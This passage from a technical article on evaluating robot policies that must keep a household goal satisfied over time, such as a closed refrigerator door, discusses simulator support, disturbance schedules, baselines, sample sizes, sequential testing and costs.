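The simulator also has to check the goal condition at every step, and the condition has to be able to become false and then true again. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each condition a function that reads the state of the simulation and returns true or false. An evaluator can call this function at any step, but some of the conditions depend on the past.

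| Condition | True when | Can the robot restore it? | What can break it besides the robot? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerator closed | its door is within 5% of its range from the closed position | yes | the simulated physics, or the evaluator |
| Food heated | its temperature is above 75°C | yes | cooling |
| Bowl clean | fewer than 50 particles of dirt cover it | yes | the evaluator |
| Lamp on | its switch is on | yes | the evaluator |
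| Food cooked | its highest temperature so far is above the cooking threshold and below the burning one | no | overheating |
| Food sliced | a blade has cut it with enough force | no need | nothing |

"Keep the soup hot" works as a maintenance goal, but "keep the soup cooked" doesn't, because soup that was once hot enough still counts as cooked after it goes cold.

A success check can also include too many conditions. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) presents a faster, ManiSkill-based version of a home-rearrangement benchmark. Its "close" task succeeds when the refrigerator door is within 1% of its range from closed, the arm is back in its resting position, the robot is stationary, and the cumulative collision force is at most 10,000 newtons. If the robot then drives away to do another task, the check becomes false although the door is still closed. Once the collision total passes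 the limit, the check can never become true again.

This affects the simple measure described earlier, the success_once rate minus the success_at_end rate. In one set of about 1,000 episodes of picking up objects, the robot succeeded at some point in 81.75% and at the end in 73.41%. Most of that gap came from collisions, not dropped objects. Shukla and colleagues also logged events such as grasps, drops and excessive collisions, and found that the robot simply dropped the object after success in 0.20% of episodes and went over the collision limit after success in another 8.13%. A maintenance test should compute g(t) from the door alone and record the robot's position and forces separately.

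For RoboCasa, the evaluator in *OpenRUA* would only have to save the result of every check instead of keeping the first success.

### Changes that the robot doesn't cause

OmniGibson, the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, already models cooling. At every step, it moves each object's temperature towards that of its surroundings, so hot food cools while the robot stands still. Genesis World's *Temperature grid* describes an option that updates the temperature of every part with thermal properties. AI2-THOR's *Material Properties*, which covers version 2.1.0, lists only three temperature levels: hot, cold and room temperature. These levels can record that soup has gone cold, but they can't show that it is about to, which a test of proactive maintenance requires.

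Dirt and switches take more work from the evaluator, who has to add new dirt or switch off a lamp with a script. Under the rules that Li and colleagues publish, the amount of dirt on an object changes when something cleans it, and a switch changes when the robot touches it. OmniGibson's *Object States* describes functions for reading and setting a state, though not every state has both.

A script can reopen a door too, but the evaluator should choose the angle. When BEHAVIOR-1K sets up a scene, its routine for opening objects picks a random position between 5% and fully open. Roughly one door in twenty would end up less than 10% open, which is much harder to notice than a wide-open door.

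A door that drifts open by itself takes more work to simulate. The physics engine moves the hinge, so a tilted cabinet could make the door drift open. But *BEHAVIOR-1K*'s list of object properties has no entry for a latch or for the magnetic seal that holds a real refrigerator shut. An evaluator would probably have to add a small closing force when the hinge angle is near zero, then check that a gentle push leaves the door ajar and a firm one latches it.

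The biggest gap is in simulating people. Li and colleagues include only activities that don't require interaction with humans, because realistic simulated people are still an open research problem. PARTNR, however, has a simulated human partner. For the refrigerator, a scripted figure that walks up, opens the door, stands there for 30 seconds and closes it might be enough. The figure has to be visible in the policy's camera images, since otherwise a deliberate opening looks the same as a door that came open by itself.

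### A policy that can wait and start again

Most of the changes so far require only programming. Getting a policy to wait and then resume is harder, as the winning BEHAVIOR entry shows. Larchenko and colleagues started from π0.5 but replaced its text input with a learned code for each of the 50 activities. That suited a competition with a fixed list of activities, but it means the policy can't take an instruction such as "until six o'clock".

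They also had to handle scenes that look alike at different points in an activity. A robot that has just picked up a radio sees almost the same image as one that is about to put it back. Their solution divides each activity into 5 to 15 stages. The model predicts the current stage from the images, and a tracker keeps the last three predictions. The tracker moves forward one stage if two of the three predictions are for the next stage, or if all three are for the one after that. It moves back one stage only if all three are for the previous stage.

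Suppose closing a refrigerator has ten stages, the robot has finished, and someone opens the door. The image now looks like stage 2, so the model repeatedly predicts stage 2. None of the three rules applies, because stage 2 isn't next to stage 10, so the tracker stays at stage 10. The memory that keeps the robot from confusing the start of a task with its end would probably also keep it from starting again. A version for maintaining goal conditions would need a rule for returning to an early stage when the condition has clearly failed.

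Earlier experiments taught robots to hold still by adding examples of waiting to the training data, but this may not be a complete solution either. Larchenko and colleagues found that their policy often finished an activity too early, which they partly blame on stretches of inactivity at the end of the demonstrations. It is difficult to teach a robot to wait when the door is closed without also teaching it to give up when the door is open.

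To make waiting possible, the benchmark should accept "hold still" as an ordinary action, keep sending camera images, and not end the episode or exhaust a call limit while the robot waits. A large AI model could use a command that waits ten seconds and then returns a new image. This would take at most 60 calls in a ten-minute window, and the robot would notice a change five seconds later on average than if it watched continuously.

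### Tracking the condition on a real robot

A real refrigerator has no simulator state to read, so the evaluator needs a sensor independent of the robot. For a door, an angle sensor on the hinge is best because it records how far the door is open. At ten readings a second, it produces 6,000 readings in a ten-minute window. A contact switch is cheaper but gives only g(t), with a tolerance that depends on where the switch is glued.

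Checking that a counter stays clear requires a camera and usually a person to judge the recording. Two people should label some of the same video independently, since they may disagree about whether a folded cloth counts as clutter. The camera should hang where the robot can't block it. If the robot's arm still hides the counter for 30 seconds of a 600-second window, the satisfaction fraction is uncertain by 0.05. The evaluator can report two scores, one counting the hidden seconds as failures and the other counting them as successes.

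### A protocol for the refrigerator door

A household benchmark would first need to define "closed". In a model from SECORO Lab's *Modelling Door States*, a fully open door is at 1.7 radians, or about 97 degrees. For a refrigerator door 60 cm wide with that range, BEHAVIOR-1K's 5% tolerance would allow a gap of about 5 cm at the handle side, and food would spoil. ManiSkill-HAB's 1% tolerance would allow about 1 cm. A reasonable rule, again with two thresholds, is to count the door as closed once it is within 1% of fully closed and as open again only beyond 2%.

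The instruction is "close the refrigerator, and keep it closed when nobody is using it until I say stop". The door starts open, and the policy has two minutes to close it. If it fails, a script or a person closes the door and returns the arm to its resting position. Either way, the ten-minute maintenance window begins once the door is closed and nothing is touching it, so even a policy that is bad at closing doors gets a maintenance score for every episode. The evaluator publishes how many episodes needed help and reports their scores separately.

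Nobody touches the door for the first two minutes of the window. A motor then opens it to 40 degrees and releases it at about 120, 240, 360 and 480 seconds. The evaluator moves each opening up to ten seconds earlier or later so a robot can't score well by pushing the door every two minutes. The schedule always leaves more than the required 90 seconds between openings, which covers the 60 seconds allowed for a repair and the minimum hold of 30 seconds. Both policies get the same opening times in the same scenes. The few seconds when the motor is moving the door don't count.

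| Type of run | Number and length | Who controls the robot | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor opens the door four times | 71 per policy, 10 minutes | the policy | satisfaction fraction, recovery latency, hold time |
| Nobody touches the door | 35 per policy, 10 minutes | the policy | how often the robot opens the door itself |
| A person opens the door for 30 seconds, then closes it | 35 per policy, 2 minutes | the policy | wrong-restoration rate, delay to the person |
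| A person opens the door and walks away | 35 per policy, 2 minutes | the policy | how often the robot closes it |
| Motor schedule, passive baseline | 20 in all, 10 minutes | nobody, the robot holds still | lower reference |
| Motor schedule, scripted repairer | 20 in all, 10 minutes | a program that reads the door angle | upper reference |

The scripted repairer drives straight to the door whenever it opens and pushes it shut. If that takes 12 seconds, as in the earlier example, the door is open for 48 of the 600 seconds and the script scores 0.92. A passive robot scores 0.20 if the door stays open once the motor has opened it. A policy that scores 0.70 therefore achieves (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.92 − 0.20), or 69%, of the script's improvement over the passive robot. A policy can exceed 100% if it is faster than the script or blocks the door.

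Before testing any policy, the evaluator should run the passive robot and the script once in every scene, to find doors that swing shut by themselves and doors the robot can't reach. The scenes should also cover several kitchens, because a result from one kitchen may not hold in others. In one test by Shukla and colleagues, a policy trained on demonstrations closed the refrigerator in 86.9% of episodes in familiar apartment layouts but never in a new one.

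The evaluator should publish the tolerance, the disturbance times, the exclusions, the number of crashes and the full goal signal of each episode along with the summary scores. The signal takes almost no storage and lets other researchers apply a different deadline without repeating the test.

### How many episodes

A ten-minute window with 30 checks per second produces 18,000 values of g(t), but they all come from one episode and aren't independent. If the door is open now, it will almost certainly be open a thirtieth of a second later, so the second value adds almost no information. Treating the values as independent would give a satisfaction fraction of 0.70 a standard error of 0.003 after a single episode, which is far too small. The four disturbances in an episode aren't independent either, because an arm that jams after the first will also fail the other three. The evaluator should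 reduce each episode to one score and calculate the uncertainty from how much the scores vary between episodes.

For two policies tested in separate scenes, the number of episodes that each policy needs is:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ².

σ is the standard deviation of the episode scores, and δ is the difference the test should detect. The two numbers in the brackets set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.10, each policy needs 142 episodes.

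The value of 0.3 is an assumption. If the scores vary half as much, 36 episodes are enough. If the value stays at 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.1 takes 566. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in a plain success rate also takes more episodes, about 385 per policy to tell 50% from 60%, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 varies more.

Testing both policies in the same scenes, with the same disturbance times, reduces the number of episodes needed if their scores are positively correlated across scenes. With a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 71 pairs, or 71 episodes per policy. On a real robot, how closely the paired scenes match depends on how accurately the scene is reset between episodes.

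*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot manipulation often have only 10 to 60 trials. With 30 episodes per policy and no pairing, the refrigerator test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 or more. It could distinguish a robot that closes the door from one that ignores it, but not two fairly good robots from each other.

These numbers apply to two particular trained policies. Showing that one training method is better than another requires several policies from each method, because training involves chance. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) trained the same policy three times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The three versions succeeded in 5.1%, 11.8% and 2.6% of 195 test scenes. Testing one version for thousands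 of extra episodes wouldn't have revealed this variation.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

The number of episodes is hard to choose before knowing how much the scores vary. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) makes this point about Barnard's test, which is a powerful way to compare two success rates but doesn't directly give the number of trials to run. Evaluators can't solve this by running an ordinary test after every episode and stopping at the first significant result, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

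Snyder and colleagues present a test called N-SCORE that allows the evaluator to check after every pair of episodes. It works for any score between 0 and 1, so it suits the satisfaction fraction. The test keeps a running number X, which starts at 1. After the old policy scores r₀ and the new one scores r₁, it updates X:

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts and depends only on earlier results. If the new policy scores 0.80, the old one scores 0.60 and ξ is 0.5, X grows by 10%. The evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better once X reaches 20, which takes 32 such results in a row. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

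N-SCORE needed 598 trials to compare policies on existing data from five simulated tasks, using partial credit for completed steps. The limit was 200 trials per policy and task, or 2,000 altogether. The best sequential test for plain success or failure needed 1,280. On five real-robot tasks with a maximum of 500 trials, N-SCORE needed 286 and the success-or-failure test needed 376. An older general-purpose method needed slightly fewer than N-SCORE on the real-robot tasks, 260, so most of the saving comes from stopping early and using finer scores.

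Sequential testing might save fewer trials in a maintenance test, which scores a share of time rather than partial credit for completed steps. The saving also depends on how different the policies are. With σ = 0.3 and no pairing, a rough calculation gives about 110 pairs for a true difference of 0.10, even with the best ξ set from the start, and a little over 30 for a difference of 0.20. Sequential testing is therefore most useful when one policy turns out to be much better than expected.

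The guarantee also requires that episodes be independent and all come from the same conditions. If the evaluator tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon, after the hinge has loosened, the test may detect the effect of the looser hinge rather than a difference between the policies. Interleaving the two policies' episodes in random order reduces this risk.

### What it would cost

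On a real robot, 142 ten-minute episodes take about 24 hours before resets. With 71 matched pairs, the same 24 hours cover both policies. The full protocol above takes 20 hours per policy, plus almost 7 hours for the two references, or about 47 hours to compare two policies. At three minutes per reset, its 392 episodes would add another 20 hours. The total is more than eight working days of eight hours, not counting the time for the first closing. That is a lot for one task, but a laboratory could manage it for a few important comparisons.

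Simulation can be much cheaper. Kshirsagar and Rypkema used the physics simulator Drake to run 200 episodes of a task in which a robot arm has 15 seconds to move a box into a circle. The run took 38 minutes on eight rented graphics processors and cost $3.49.

Each episode took about 78 seconds of computing for at most 15 seconds of simulated time. At the same rate, 142 ten-minute episodes would take 124 processor-hours and cost about $99. The price could be lower, because part of the 78 seconds may be start-up time, or higher, because the policy tested was small and a VLA needs more computing. The table compares this estimate with those for other simulators.

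| Setting | Published speed | Time for 142 ten-minute episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real robot | real time | 24 hours, plus resets |
| Drake, one rented processor | 78 s per episode of up to 15 s | 124 hours |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge, one machine | 500 episodes in about 10 days | at least 52 hours |
| RoboCasa, without images or a policy | 31.9 steps per second | 15 hours, at 20 steps per simulated second |
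| ManiSkill-HAB, without a policy | about 4,300 steps per second | 7 minutes |

The last two speeds come from Shukla and colleagues, who developed ManiSkill-HAB. ManiSkill-HAB reaches its top speed only when thousands of copies of the scene run at once, so a single set of 142 episodes would take longer than seven minutes. Running a large policy would take up most of that time anyway.

The $3.50 experiment also shows why a passive baseline is worth running. In 5 of the 200 scenes, the box started directly above the circle, and the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Half of the ten successes recorded for the weakest of the three policies came from these scenes. In a maintenance test the error would be larger, because the box would probably stay in the circle and give an idle robot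 a satisfaction fraction close to 1 in those scenes.

Kshirsagar and Rypkema excluded the five scenes and confirmed every other success by watching the recording. Instead of watching 24 hours of a closed refrigerator, an evaluator can use the goal signal to find the moments to check. Watching ten seconds around each of eight openings and closings per episode would take about three hours for all 142 episodes.

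A benchmark that uses simulation still needs real tests. Li and colleagues trained a policy to choose actions in a simulated apartment, where it collected the trash in about 40% of 50 runs. In the real apartment that the simulation copied, it failed all 26 runs. A sensible compromise is to use simulation to find the policies worth testing and to choose the schedule, then run the real robot on the few comparisons that matter.

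### What can and can't be shorter

The first way to save time is to test a single disturbance before running the whole protocol. If a policy never closes the reopened door in 35 two-minute episodes, which take 70 minutes in total, its true restoration rate is probably below 10%, and opening the door another 284 times would add little. Current VLAs that have no way to wait might well fail this first test.

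After a controller shuts itself down, a simulator can keep running without calling the policy or rendering camera images. On a real robot, the evaluator could end the episode at that point if the passive runs have shown what the door does when nobody closes it.

Many short windows can replace one long one if the risk of losing the condition stays constant over time. A fault that happens once every six hours on average should show up about four times in 142 ten-minute windows. Long runs are still needed to catch faults that build up, such as a battery running down, a robot slowly losing track of its position, or an AI model's record of past events growing too long.

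Tests of slow decay are the hardest to shorten. Suppose soup stays hot for an hour, and the robot then needs a minute to reheat it. The satisfaction fraction is 60/61, or 0.98. If the evaluator makes the soup cool 60 times as fast, it stays hot for only a minute, the robot still needs a minute to reheat it, and the score falls to 0.50. The faster test shows whether the robot reacts to cold soup, but its score is a poor measure of how well the robot would keep soup hot in a real kitchen.

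Skipping the hours of waiting is better because the soup still cools at a realistic speed. In OmniGibson, the evaluator can set the soup to 76°C, just above the threshold, and see whether the robot turns on the heat in time. But the test can't show whether the robot would still be monitoring the soup after hours of waiting.

That requires a few full-length runs. Three eight-hour runs take as long as the 142 short episodes but are far too few to compare two policies. The evaluator should therefore describe each loss individually instead of averaging them. Simulation helps less here than with short episodes, because one long run can't be split between machines. At the speed of the $3.50 experiment, eight simulated hours would take about 42 hours on one processor.
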